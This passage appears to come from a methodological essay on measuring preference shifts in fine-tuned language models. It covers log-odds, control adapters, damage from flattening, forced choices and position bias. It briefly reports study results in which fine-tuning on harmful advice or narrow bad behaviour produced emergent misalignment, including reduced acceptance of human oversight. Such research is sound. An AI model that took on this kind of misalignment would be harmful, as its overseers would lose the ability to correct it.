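Fortier and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning amplifies existing tendencies and doesn't introduce new ones, at least at low doses. They may be right, but simple arithmetic could also produce much of the pattern.

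### Percentage points and log-odds

A rise from 2% to 12% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both 10 points, but the first makes the answer six times as common and the second only 1.2 times. Log-odds are another way to compare them. The odds of the target are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(T / (1 − T))

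On this scale the first rise is 1.90 and the second is 0.41.

The reason for using this odd-looking scale lies in the softmax formula. If the target is a single token t and the temperature is 1, dividing its probability by that of all other tokens cancels the denominator:

T / (1 − T) = exp(uₜ) / Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(uⱼ)

Adding an amount δ to the target's score, and leaving the other scores alone, multiplies the odds by exp(δ). The log-odds then rise by exactly δ, whatever the starting rate was. The shift in points depends heavily on it, as these figures for δ = 2 show:

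| Starting rate | Rate afterwards | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06 | 2 |
| 2% | 13% | 11 | 2 |
| 30% | 76% | 46 | 2 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 | 2 |

The first three rows look a lot like the results of the metaphor experiment, with a large increase for the favourite image, a small one for the rare image and no visible one for the sandwich. A single training example might have raised every image's score by about the same amount, but this is only a guess because Fortier and colleagues report how often each image appeared, not its score.

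Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly training affected the model, especially when comparing targets with different starting rates, while percentage points are better for measuring what users will notice. If a million people ask the model for a condiment, a 10-point increase means 100,000 more recommendations of mustard, whether mustard's starting rate was 2% or 50%.

Log-odds are very noisy when the rate of target answers is near zero, and at exactly zero they are minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the number of target answers and the number of other answers. Even then, going from no "mustard" in 50 replies to one raises the log-odds by 1.1, a large increase that could easily be due to luck.

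The other drawback is that averaging the rates can understate the effect of fine-tuning. In the earlier example, mustard had a rate of 6% on thirty questions and 63% on ten. If fine-tuning adds 1 to mustard's log-odds on every question, the two rates become 15% and 82%, and the average goes from 20% to 32%. The log-odds of those averages differ by only about 0.6. To recover the true shift of 1, a researcher has to calculate the log-odds for each question before averaging, which brings back the noise. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids this, where the provider allows it.

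### The runner-up problem

Neither scale fixes the problem that mustard, the runner-up to ketchup, tends to gain whenever ketchup loses.

Suppose the original model answers "ketchup" 80% of the time, "mustard" 18.2% and "relish" 1.8%. Training on posts by the forum's members, who are rude about ketchup, lowers ketchup's score by 1 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Ketchup then falls to 59.5%, while relish rises to 3.6% and mustard to 36.8%. Mustard's rate has doubled, a shift of nearly 19 points or 0.96 in log-odds, even though training did not change its score.

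More generally, let L be the leading answer's starting rate and L′ its rate after fine-tuning. If the other answers keep their proportions to one another, the target's shift is

(L − L′) × T / (1 − L)

where T is the target's starting rate. The fraction T / (1 − L) is the target's share of the answers that don't go to the leader. In the census it is 0.91 for mustard, so every 10 points that ketchup loses give mustard 9.1. Other categories have equally dominant runners-up. Tesla took 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and "broccoli" took 83% of the vegetables other than "carrot".

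Some kinds of training may favour the runner-up even more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that when training lowers an answer's probability, as it does for the worse answer in a pair, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other answer was already the most likely. It calls this the squeezing effect. Lowering "ketchup" would therefore mostly raise "mustard". Lowering "relish" would mostly raise "ketchup", which agrees with a derivation in *SPS* (2026) that penalising unlikely answers concentrates probability on the top one. The effect would apply to an adapter trained on pairs of answers, but not to one trained only on forum posts, because that training penalises no answers in this way.

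Comparing mustard with relish helps to diagnose the problem. In the example, mustard was about ten times as common as relish both before and after training. If training had raised mustard's own score by 1, the ratio would have risen from 10 to 27. But at a rate of 1.8%, relish would appear only 36 times in 2,000 replies, so the estimated ratio would be rough at best.

### Choosing better targets

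It is easier to start with a target that doesn't have this problem. By the formula, the target should have a small share of the answers other than the most common one, but it shouldn't be so rare that its rate is at the floor. A category without a dominant answer can satisfy both conditions. In the census, "diamond" made up 30% of the gemstone answers, "sapphire" 27%, "ruby" 21% and "emerald" 14%. If diamond lost 10 points, ruby would gain 3 and emerald 2.

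Ruby has another advantage. Fine-tuning can make a model more or less decisive in general, much as changing the temperature would. A more decisive model gives the leading answers more often and the rare ones less often, while the frequency of an answer in between, such as ruby, hardly changes. If the remaining 8% of gemstone answers is split equally among four gemstones, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raises diamond from 30% to 33% and lowers emerald from 14% to 13%, while ruby stays at 21%. In the condiment example, the same change lowers mustard from 18% to 13%, and raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 raises it to 23%.

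These are pooled rates again, and a particular model might answer "diamond" every time. A researcher should look for suitable targets in the model's own replies, then collect fresh replies to measure the starting rate. Some answers will look rare in the first batch only by chance, and their rates would appear to rise in the next batch without any training.

When the training data dictate the target, as with the mustard forum, the questions can still vary. Before fine-tuning, the model's top answer is probably ketchup for burgers, but it may be mayonnaise for tuna sandwiches and soy sauce for dumplings. If mustard's score rises relative to all three, a fall in ketchup's score can't be the whole explanation.

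Testing one target is also weak evidence for a claim about a kind of training. In the metaphor experiment, the same treatment, one example of the model's favourite image, gave results from 48% to 92% depending on the topic. A test of only one topic would have missed this range. The adapters for other condiments suggested earlier would help. A researcher could make them by rewriting the mustard posts to praise relish or mayonnaise, then measure all three condiments in all three models. This would also expose the runner-up problem, because mustard would then rise after training on praise for relish.

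## Separating the target effect from the effects of fine-tuning

Subtracting the starting rate corrects for how often the model already answered "mustard" before training. The shift still includes every effect of training on the model's answers, including effects unrelated to mustard. Fine-tuning on any forum might make the model more willing to give an opinion, or damage it. Fine-tuning on posts by any group of condiment enthusiasts might make it less likely to choose ketchup. To measure how much of the shift is specific to mustard, a researcher needs to compare the model with other fine-tuned models.

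### Three comparisons

Suppose the original model answers "mustard" to 18% of condiment questions and the mustard model to 40%. The researcher trains two more adapters in the same way. The first, trained on a gardening forum that never mentions condiments, gives a control model. The second is trained on the mustard posts, rewritten to praise relish.

| Model | Answers "mustard" | Mustard model's lead |
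|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 22 points |
| Control | 22% | 18 points |
| Relish model | 31% | 9 points |
| Mustard model | 40% | |

The shift is the fine-tuned model's lead over the original model. Its lead over the control excludes the 4 points that fine-tuning on gardening posts also produces. Its lead over the relish model also excludes any effect of fine-tuning on enthusiastic posts about condiments, such as a weaker preference for ketchup.

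Subtracting the control model's shift from the mustard model's gives the difference of shifts:

D = (T_target − T_start) − (T_control − T_start) = T_target − T_control

The starting rate cancels out of D because both adapters modify the same original model and both models answer the same questions. Reporting the two shifts separately is still useful. If the mustard model had stayed at 18% while the control fell to 10%, D would be 8 points, even though the mustard model answered "mustard" no more often than the original. That wouldn't meet our definition of an acquired preference, which requires a change in the model's answers.

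The comparison with the relish model is also biased, because training on praise for relish makes that model answer "relish" more often and therefore "mustard" less often. Suppose the relish model answers "relish" 20% of the time and the mustard model does so 2% of the time. When the relish replies are excluded, mustard's rate is 39% in the relish model and 41% in the mustard model, so the lead shrinks from 9 points to 2. A researcher who compares models trained towards different targets should therefore also calculate the rates after excluding replies that name the rival target.

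Results from Kaplan show how much a control can change the interpretation. Kaplan compared a version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on harmful advice with a control fine-tuned on correct advice. On questions about self-interest, the original model gave the aligned answer 95.6% of the time, the control 96.6% and the harmful version 84.5%. The shift was −11.1 points and D was −12.1, so the control made little difference. On questions about accepting human oversight, the rates were 91.4%, 88.5% and 85.8%, so about half of the 5.6-point fall also appeared in the control. The control also refused fewer harmful requests than the original model (79% against 87%). Kaplan describes this as a known side effect of harmless fine-tuning, although the difference is within the noise for so few requests.

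### Making a control model

Ideally, the control's training data would differ from the target data only in lacking the target preference. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless replies, using the same settings and training seed.

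The controls showed almost no misalignment when asked the same test questions. The questions alone therefore did not cause the bad answers, even though many of them invite bad behaviour.

The equivalent control for mustard would keep the question that opens each forum thread and replace the replies with ones that recommend no condiment. The gardening posts are a looser control because they change the subject as well as the opinion.

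Training randomness seems able to contribute to a difference between a model and its control even when the two share a seed, although Domingues and colleagues say it can't. The shared seed gives both adapters the same random starting numbers, but they then learn from different replies, and another seed could widen or narrow the gap between them. Results from the belief adapters discussed earlier imply a standard deviation of about 3 points between seeds. Combined with an error of 2 points from the questions and replies, this gives D a standard error of 4.7 points with one adapter of each kind, or 3.2 with three of each, if the adapters vary independently. Sharing seeds may reduce these figures, but a researcher would have to train several pairs to find out.

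Fine-tuning can also change a control model in ways its training data don't suggest. Wu and colleagues trained neutral adapters on unemotional replies to everyday situations, then tested them on 40 messages from users in distress. The neutral version of Llama 3.1 8B suggested seeking help 33 points less often than the original, and the neutral version of Qwen3-8B did so 23 points less often. Wu and colleagues attribute these drops to training the model to speak as an ordinary person. If they had tested only a model trained to believe it was worthless, a similar drop would have seemed to result from that belief.

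### The belief-training study

Wu and colleagues used all three comparisons in their main experiment. They combined 173 everyday situations with questions such as "What went through your mind?" to make 343 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a first-person reply from each of the six beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable and their opposites, worthy, lovable and capable), along with a neutral one. The belief adapters therefore learned from the same prompts and differed only in the replies, of which each had about 343. At most 1.2% of the replies for any belief contained a word that named a belief.

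The test was an inventory of 96 situations written by clinicians, with 12 for each of eight levels of Beck's cognitive model. In this model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief about oneself shapes a person's thoughts, feelings and actions. Nine clinically trained raters who didn't know the intended beliefs identified them correctly for 79.5% of the inventory's replies, compared with 16.7% by chance. Among the negative beliefs, they most often confused "unlovable" with "worthless", which may explain why training on "unlovable" raised "worthless" even more.

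The training replies expressed immediate thoughts, one of the eight levels. Wu and colleagues excluded that level from the main analysis, along with two others that overlapped with the training prompts. The remaining 60 items covered five untrained levels: statements of core belief, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

At those untrained levels, the average share of choices going to the trained belief went from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, the rise of 14 to 24 points mentioned earlier. The rise was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, at 23.9 points. Every model showed a rise at every untrained level, though it was often smaller for coping than for statements of core belief. The rise was 0.70 to 1.38 times as large as at the level the models had trained on, so the training affected much more than immediate thoughts.

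Wu and colleagues trained neutral adapters for three of the models, with three seeds each, and the comparison with these adapters mostly supports this result. In each of these models, the belief adapter chose its belief more often than the neutral adapter with the same seed did, in all 18 combinations of belief and seed. Training on just any reply to these prompts therefore doesn't produce the effect.

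But much of the shift toward "worthy" also occurred with neutral training. The neutral adapters raised the choice of "worthy" by 24.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 13.9 in Qwen3-8B and 15.6 in Gemma-4-E4B. Llama originally chose "worthy" on 25% of the items, and after training on supposedly neutral replies it did so on about half. The adapters trained on "worthy" exceeded the neutral ones by 5.0 to 16.7 points. Even if Llama had the largest of these margins, neutral training produced about 60% of the rise that training on "worthy" did. Perhaps this is because an unemotional reply to a late bus resembles what someone secure in their own worth would say.

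### Why the average hides this

The average shift over the six beliefs can't reveal the problem with "worthy". A model chooses one reply per item, so the shares of the six beliefs add up to 100% both before and after training. Whatever one belief gains, the others lose. If cₖ is the neutral adapter's shift for belief k, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆ = 0

Let sₖ be the shift towards belief k in the adapter trained on it. The average difference of shifts is then

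(1/6) Σₖ (sₖ − cₖ) = (1/6) Σₖ sₖ

The control cancels out in the average. For the three models with neutral adapters, the averages were 22.0, 19.2 and 18.9 points whether or not Wu and colleagues subtracted the control. The effect of neutral training therefore can't have inflated the averages, but this result doesn't show whether the same is true for any single belief.

Suppose each of the six beliefs had shown a shift of 20 points in Llama. Neutral training raised "worthy" by 24.4 points there, so it must have lowered the other five by an average of 4.9. Subtracting the control would change the shift for "worthy" to −4.4 points and raise the average for the other five to 24.9. The overall average would still be 20, even though the adapter trained on "worthy" would choose it less often than the neutral adapter.

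A mustard test with only one target doesn't even give a reliable average, because nothing cancels the control's shift. A test of several condiments from a fixed list has the same problem as the belief study, so the researcher should report D for each condiment. Domingues and colleagues give a related reason to report results separately. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers can differ greatly in which of eight behaviours changed.

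### Comparing one trained belief with another

The belief adapters can also serve as controls for one another. All of them learned to reply briefly, in the first person, to the same prompts, so a difference between two of them can't come from the reply style or the prompts. It can still come from tone, since three of the beliefs are negative and three positive. Wu and colleagues tested how well tone alone predicted the changes in a model left out of the analysis. Tone explained 30% of the variation, and adding the trained belief raised this to 40%.

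The clearest such comparison is of behaviour outside the inventory. Wu and colleagues gave the "incapable" and "capable" adapters multiple-choice factual questions and added the option "I don't know". On questions that both adapters answered correctly without this option, the "incapable" adapter gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" one did. Damage to the model's knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because the two adapters' scores without the option differed by at most 2.2 points.

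The effect wasn't always specific to that pair. In Gemma-4-E4B, "I don't know" gained 11.9 points for "incapable" relative to "capable", but it also gained 7.4 for "worthless" relative to "worthy" and 6.2 for "unlovable" relative to "lovable". If Wu and colleagues had compared only the first pair, the whole 11.9-point gain might have looked like a result of feeling incapable.

### When training flattens the answers

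Training can also damage a model so that its choices become more random. Suppose the original model gives one of ten answers to "Name a condiment", and 2% of its answers are relish. If training the relish model moves every answer's rate halfway to 10%, the rate each would have if the model picked evenly, relish rises to 6% even though the model has acquired no preference for it.

The last column of the table shows a different model, which also answers "relish" 6% of the time but has kept the other answers in their original proportions:

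| Answer | Before | Flattened | Only relish favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketchup | 50% | 30% | 48.0% |
| Mustard | 20% | 15% | 19.2% |
| Mayonnaise | 10% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Soy sauce | 6% | 8% | 5.8% |
| Hot sauce | 4% | 7% | 3.8% |
| Relish | 2% | 6% | 6.0% |
| Horseradish, chutney, tartare sauce and harissa, each | 2% | 6% | 1.9% |

Relish's rate has tripled and its log-odds have risen by 1.1 in both models, so counting only relish can't distinguish them. In the flattened model, the rates of horseradish, chutney, tartare sauce and harissa have also tripled, even though nobody trained the model to prefer them, while in the other model these answers have become slightly rarer.

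More generally, if training moves each answer a fraction λ of the way to an even split over N answers, an answer that starts at rate p shifts by

λ (1/N − p)

Flattening raises the rates of answers that started below the even rate, the rarest most of all, and lowers the rates of those that started above it. If the researcher plots each answer's shift against its starting rate, a flattened model's answers lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. Flattening alone doesn't explain a target well above that line. Real damage won't be this regular, and open questions have no fixed number of possible answers, but the researcher can still compare the target with answers that started at about the same rate.

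Flattening can also hide a preference. In the table, it lowers mustard from 20% to 15%. If the mustard posts had also added 5 points, the measured shift would be zero. This differs from a ceiling effect, because mustard had plenty of room to rise.

A control model accounts for flattening only if its training flattens the answers as much as the target model's training does, and bland posts may flatten them less than strange ones do. A model trained towards another target is probably the better comparison here. If the mustard posts flatten the answers as much as the relish posts do, relish will reach about 6% in the mustard model too.

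Checking the quality of the replies is less useful for this purpose. Domingues and colleagues exclude incoherent replies from their misalignment rates and test separately whether a model has lost ability. These are sensible precautions against severe damage, but a coherence check would not exclude "horseradish" as an answer to "Name a condiment".

### Evidence of damage in real models

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) measured how much synthetic-document training, a common kind of fine-tuning, damages a model's preferences in general. In this method, researchers write thousands of invented articles, reports and letters that describe a false fact or a trait of the model, then train the model on them as ordinary text. The study used documents about four traits, including a strong concern for animal welfare and a habit of self-promotion.

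To measure the damage, they used decisiveness, a score for how strongly a model prefers one thing to another on average. They asked each model to make 12,500 choices between pairs drawn from 500 items, in random order. They then fitted a value μ to each item, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over all pairs of items, here multiplied by 100. A model that is evenly split on every pair scores 0, and one that is certain about every pair scores 100.

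Training on the documents lowered Qwen3-14B's decisiveness from 65.3 to 33.4, averaged over the four traits. If all pairs were equally lopsided, the model would have gone from choosing the preferred item 83% of the time to 67%. The items had nothing to do with the target, so this is the same kind of damage as in the flattening example, although the score doesn't show how the answers to open questions changed. Because the order of each pair was random, a model that always picked the first item would also score close to zero, so a low score can reflect a habit of choosing by position as well as indifference.

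The documents also affected what the models treated as real. Nutter and colleagues asked questions such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The training documents mention an invented company, Nexus Research, and its language model, so the probability of "real" was supposed to rise for those names. In one sample of names, it rose from 17% to 94% in Qwen3-14B. But it also rose from 6% to 60% for made-up names that the documents weren't about, such as Orrenhaus Labs, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter. Testing only the target names would not have shown that the model had become much more likely to call anything real.

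### What grafting changed and what it cost

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a model that had already learned to be an assistant. Their alternative, grafting, is to train the adapter on the base model and then add it to the instruction-tuned version. The adapter fits both versions because their weights have the same shape. Only the model used for training changes, while the documents and training settings stay the same.

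The table compares the two methods. The reality gap is the average belief in real things, such as penicillin, minus the average belief in made-up ones. Expression measures how clearly the trained trait appears in replies to 200 prompts, scored by another model using six yes-or-no questions per reply. All scores are out of 100.

| Model and measure | Before | Direct training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
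| Qwen3-14B, decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, reality gap | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, expression | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, decisiveness | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reality gap | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, expression | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Grafting damaged both models less than direct training did, but it also taught them less of the trait. Trait expression was 7.3 points lower in Qwen and 32.1 points lower in Llama. The grafted Llama gained only about a third as much expression over the original model as the directly trained one. Some of grafting's better scores may therefore come from weaker learning. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that stronger expression often goes with more damage.

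In a separate experiment with false facts on Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues compared the grafted model with an early version of the directly trained one, taken as soon as it believed the false facts about as strongly (84.2, against 81.8 for the grafted model). The early version's decisiveness had already fallen to 33.1, while the grafted model's was 60.1. Weaker learning can't explain that difference, at least for false facts in this model.

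The measure of decisiveness and the 500 items come from Tan, Bostock and colleagues' informal research note, *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026). They tested models that other researchers had trained to show particular faults, and almost all were less decisive than the original models. Many still did well on a standard test of general knowledge, so a good score on such a test doesn't rule out this kind of damage.

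They also found that training can raise a target rate more directly. Of 18,584 replies from Qwen models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned the invented company or its language model. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% had no connection to the prompt. A mustard model with this fault would mention mustard when asked about train times.

One reader objected that the fall in decisiveness might be real but the other evidence of damage was weak, because most of these models were still about as good at being assistants as before. We think that's a fair objection to calling the models ruined, but it matters less for a preference test, because a model can remain a good assistant while its rarer answers become more common, which would appear as a shift in the test.

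Measuring damage also requires a control. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues did the later training of the base version of Qwen3-14B themselves, using far less data than its developers would. Their control, which was trained on ordinary web text instead of the synthetic documents, had a decisiveness of 18, while the model trained directly on the documents scored 11. Measured against the control, the documents lowered decisiveness by 7 points. A comparison with the released Qwen, which scored 65.3, would put the loss at 54.

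## What a forced choice reveals

Open questions leave the researcher with refusals, hedges and lists to sort, and an answer such as "harissa" may never come up. A forced choice avoids both problems by naming the options and asking the model to pick one. The prompt "Which do you prefer? A: mustard. B: ketchup. Reply with only A or B" should produce a single letter, which software can count without a rule for scoring lists.

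### What listing the options gains and loses

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used this format to study taste in films because models trained to sound neutral tend to hedge when asked for an opinion. They asked each of eight models 20,000 times which of two films it preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 200 films. When a critically acclaimed film with little commercial success was paired with a box-office hit that critics had ignored, the models chose the acclaimed film 66 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An open question could hardly have shown this, because models asked to "name a good film" would almost never mention *Pather Panchali*, a 1955 Indian film that ranked near the top.

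The drawback of a forced choice is that the question contains the target. A model might pick mustard whenever a menu lists it, yet never suggest it unprompted. A model can also suggest mustard unprompted but not pick it from a menu, if the forum posts taught it only that mustard is common. A forced choice therefore measures how the model ranks the listed condiments, while the answer to an open question also depends on how readily the model recalls each one.

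A forced choice also has no option for indifference, and an indifferent model's answers won't necessarily split evenly. For example, *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on whether an item was among someone's top choices when a tie made the question impossible to settle. When the researchers removed the option "uncertain", almost all of the answers that had been "uncertain" became "yes".

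### From choices to utilities

Ten condiments make 45 possible pairs, and researchers usually combine the results with a random-utility model. This model gives each option a mean utility μ. For each comparison, it adds random noise to both means and picks the option with the higher total. An option with a slightly higher mean wins slightly more than half the time, and one with a much higher mean wins nearly always.

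Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this to 500 possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, swapped the order of the options, and usually sampled each prompt ten times. They assumed that the noise follows a bell curve with its own variance σ² for each option, so that

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

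The earlier formula for decisiveness is the special case in which every variance is 1. Software estimates the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. Jee and Shaw used the closely related Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing x over y are μₓ − μᵧ.

Suppose ketchup has a mean utility of 1, mustard 0.3 and relish −0.4, all with a variance of 1. Ketchup's lead over mustard is 0.7, and Φ(0.7/√2) is 0.69, so the model picks ketchup 69% of the time and mustard 31%. The table shows what happens if fine-tuning raises mustard's utility by 1 or instead lowers ketchup's by 1.

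| Choice | Before | Mustard up by 1 | Ketchup down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard over ketchup | 31% | 58% | 58% |
| Mustard over relish | 69% | 89% | 69% |
| Ketchup over relish | 84% | 84% | 61% |

A forced choice between mustard and ketchup gives the same result whether training raised the model's preference for mustard or lowered its preference for ketchup. Comparing each with relish distinguishes the two cases. Open questions are less useful here because mustard gains whenever ketchup loses, and relish appears too rarely to help. The forced-choice test needs only a few alternatives that training didn't affect.

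However, utilities are always relative. If fine-tuning lowered the utility of ketchup, relish and every other rival by 1, the results would be the same as if it had raised mustard's by 1. Jee and Shaw acknowledge the same limit in their film rankings, which can't show whether a model's choice reflects attraction to the acclaimed film or aversion to the blockbuster.

For language models, the noise assumption follows from how tokens are sampled. Buchanan and Foster show that sampling a token is mathematically the same as adding random noise to every token's score and taking the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, and temperature sets its size. So if a model answers with a single letter, the difference between the scores of "A" and "B" acts as the difference in utility. But those scores belong to letters in a particular prompt, so they can reflect both a preference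 for mustard and a preference for option A regardless of its content.

### Whether "always A" means indifference

A model sometimes answers "A" to a pair of options and answers "A" again after they have swapped places. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models repeat a letter on pairs where they have no confident preference. GPT-4o usually repeats "A" on such pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeats "B".
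2. A chooser who has no preference but must answer needs some way to pick, and always giving the same letter is one.
3. If a repeated letter expresses indifference, then treating it as a 50–50 preference should help the fitted utilities predict the model's other choices.
4. It does help. Across many models, utilities fitted to the average of both orders predicted comparisons left out of the fitting much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

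In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It took the money both times when the sum was $10,000 and the car both times when it was $1,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" both times. The model evidently read the options and had a preference at the higher and lower sums, so its repeated "A" suggests that it considered $3,000 and the car about equally good.

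Alternatively, the model may tend to pick the option in a certain position, and this tendency may determine its answer when its preference is weak. Suppose being option A adds 1 to an option's score, and GPT-4o prefers the car to $3,000 by 0.5. At temperature 0, it will then answer "A" in both orders, even though it prefers the car. If it prefers $10,000 to the car by 2, and the car to $1,000 by 2, it will choose the option it prefers in both comparisons, whatever the order, so this tendency can explain every result in the example.

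It also explains the improved fit. Averaging removes most of position's influence from the data, whatever that influence expresses, so the fitted utilities should predict better under either account. Step 1 doesn't help decide between the two accounts because it is partly true by definition. Mazeika and colleagues count a preference as confident if the model picks the same option in both orders, and a model that answers with the same letter both times can't do that.

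Other evidence suggests that favouring a position is a habit, not only a way of breaking ties. Buchanan and Foster found that an option's position can affect its score even when there is no tie. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to separate tie-breaking from distorted judgement by classing each preference as robust, fragile or indifferent. They report that the order of the options can lead a model to choose one that is strictly worse.

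A more direct test is whether the supposed indifference persists when conditions change. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas and collected 20 answers in each order. They called a dilemma locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of the 18 through a subscription client and on 7 through the provider's API. With reasoning on, it was locked on 4 through the API. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 18 locked dilemmas to 4 when it had room to reason.

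Chance alone would produce some locking. If a model tossed a coin for every answer, a set of 20 answers would have a majority for one letter about 82% of the time. Two sets would both have a majority about 68% of the time, and the majorities would match in half of those cases. Chance would therefore produce locking in about 34% of dilemmas, or about 6 of the 18. The counts for Opus (11) and DeepSeek (18) are above this, while the lower counts are close to or below it.

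Won and colleagues also measured how far each model's choices were from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus's score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when only the client changed, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.06 to 0.63 with reasoning. Both models then made definite choices on many dilemmas where they had looked neutral. DeepSeek may have been indifferent until reasoning gave it a preference, and Won and colleagues don't call the later reading its true one. This explanation fits Opus less well, because Opus became more decisive before reasoning was switched on.

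We think a repeated letter shows only that the preference is weaker than the pull of the position. Sometimes the preference will be close to zero, as Mazeika and colleagues suppose, but it doesn't have to be. Their car example could test this with smaller steps. If GPT-4o were truly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should take $3,500 over the car in both orders. If it kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $5,000, it couldn't be indifferent between the car and every one of those sums, unless it was also indifferent between $2,000 and $5,000. (People do behave a little like this when options are hard to compare, so even a wide range wouldn't settle the matter completely.)

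The two accounts can lead to different estimates. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written itself, position decided 72% of the pairs. It chose its own text in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. If the model was indifferent in the pairs decided by position, 63% is a fair summary. If it had a weak preference in those pairs, 63% is too low. The 83% is also unreliable, because it leaves out the pairs where the preference may be weakest.

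In the mustard test, position bias can completely hide a shift in preference. Suppose option A gets a bonus of 1, and the original model prefers mayonnaise to mustard by 0.5. Fine-tuning raises mustard's score by 1, so the new model prefers mustard by 0.5. At temperature 0, both models answer "A" in both orders, so the target rate is 50% before and after. If fine-tuning had raised mustard's score by 1.6 instead, the rate would have risen to 100%.

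### Choices that go round in circles

Assigning each condiment a single utility makes sense only if the model's choices are transitive, meaning that a model that prefers mustard to ketchup and ketchup to relish also prefers mustard to relish. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that models' pairwise choices often failed to form a consistent ranking and were sometimes circular.

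Later results looked better. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models. In the film study, between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes and two of those are cycles.

A single ranking plus noise can produce rare cycles, so Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test called strong stochastic transitivity. If every option has a fixed utility and the same kind of independent noise, and P(x ≻ y) and P(y ≻ z) are both at least one half, then P(x ≻ z) must be at least as large as each of them. For example, if such a model picks mustard over ketchup 70% of the time and ketchup over relish 80% of the time, it must pick mustard over relish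 at least 80% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They presented the pairs in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than sampling noise could explain. They were still significant (p < 0.01) for every model and set when the analysis used only one wording and one order, so mixing wordings or orders can't be the whole cause. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

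They suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and that each reply follows one of them. This is the voting paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose a third of a model's replies follow each of these rankings:

- mustard, ketchup, relish
- ketchup, relish, mustard
- relish, mustard, ketchup

Mustard then beats ketchup in two thirds of replies, ketchup beats relish in two thirds, and relish beats mustard in two thirds. Each ranking is consistent on its own, but the combined preferences form a cycle. Statistical models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than those with a single ranking. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking for the jokes, while Gemma 4 31B needed about three for the jokes and one for the moral dilemmas.

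The result is less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it may seem, because the strict condition follows from giving every option the same amount of noise, and Mazeika and colleagues let the amount vary. Suppose the model's utilities for mustard and ketchup hardly vary, while its utility for harissa varies a lot. It could then pick mustard over ketchup nearly every time, ketchup over harissa 57% of the time and mustard over harissa only 63% of the time, all with a single ranking. But no choice of means and variances can produce an actual cycle, like the one in GPT-OSS 20B. Cycles also appeared when models compared city populations, which have a single right order, so they aren't specifically evidence of conflicting tastes.

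Results of the mustard test should include the shift against each rival as well as the average. A model that now picks mustard over ketchup but no longer over relish may have the same average rate as before, and a fitted utility would obscure the change.

### Stated preferences and other behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from behavior. The question "Which condiment do you prefer?" elicits a stated preference, even if the answer is a forced choice. It would be useful to know whether such answers predict anything else the model does.

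*Mind the Gap* compared stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. For stated preferences, the models chose between pairs of values from a set of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy. For revealed preferences, they chose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, where each action counted for or against certain values. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each model's two rankings of the values.

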